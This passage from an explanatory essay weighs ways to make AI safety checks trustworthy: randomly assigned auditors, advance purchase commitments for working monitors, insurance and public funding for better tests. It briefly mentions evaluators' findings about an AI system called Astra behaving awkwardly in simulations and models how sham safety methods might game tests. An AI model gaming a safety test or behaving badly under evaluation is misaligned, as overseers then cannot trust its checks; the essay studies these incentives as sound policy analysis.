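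The best evidence for stopping companies from choosing and paying their own auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Fixed pay might have achieved less without the rechecks.

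Parts of this arrangement exist in AI safety. METR says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, and taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. Both have produced findings awkward for OpenAI, about the Hugging Face attack and Astra's behaviour in simulations. But developers still decide how much access to give outside testers, and no central body assigns testers to them.

### Promising to buy a method that works

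Under an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set amount for a product that does not yet exist if it passes an agreed test. The buyer pays nothing if it fails. Suppose a new monitor would cost $20 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working. A promise of $80 million is worth $24 million on average to the developer, enough to justify trying.

Governments and the Gates Foundation used this approach for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, pledging $1.5 billion in a scheme that began in 2009. Manufacturers then supplied the vaccines to poor countries on a large scale. However, suitable vaccines were already late in development, so the scheme is better evidence about expanding production than about inventing something. Health authorities also had established ways to test whether a vaccine worked.

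Nobody appears to have made a large commitment of this kind for an AI safety method. The test would be the hardest part to write. In the example, honest development earns an average profit of $4 million. A sham that costs $2 million to build and has a 10% chance of passing earns an average of $6 million. Honest work is more profitable only if fewer than 7.5% of shams pass, and raising the prize without improving the test makes cheating more attractive.

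Secure software may be a good place to start, because ARIA already has independent attackers who try to break into what its teams build. A government could promise to buy software that survived several rounds of such attacks.

### Insurance

Insurers lose money when they overrate a safeguard, which gives them a better reason than most auditors have to find out whether it works. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a $20 million accident, and a working monitor would cut this to 2%. The monitor would save the insurer $600,000 on average, so the insurer could offer a large discount for installing it. If the insurer thinks the monitor has only a 30% chance of working, the discount can't exceed $180,000. The company would not then buy the monitor for $200,000, so the monitor's maker would have a strong reason to pay for a convincing test.

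In 2025 Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combined a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. But several other insurers asked American regulators that year for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. It is too early to know whether companies insured under the new policies have fewer accidents.

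Insurance will do the least to reduce the worst risks. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening and would cost $10 billion, but the policy pays out at most $50 million. The expected loss is $10 million, of which the insurer bears only $50,000, so it has little reason to examine the safeguards that would prevent the disaster. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and few exist for advanced AI.

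### Public money for better tests

All these arrangements need tests that can distinguish a sound method from a sham, but no single buyer has much reason to pay for one, a problem that public funding can solve. For example, a better test that costs $3 million and saves each of 50 buyers $200,000 is worth $10 million in total, but a buyer who paid for it alone would lose $2.8 million.

Britain has started to do this on a small scale. In September 2025 the government promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop ways of checking AI systems. It planned to open the first round in spring 2026. It is too early to judge the results. The money would help buyers most if each funded team had to publish how often its test passes systems with a known fault.
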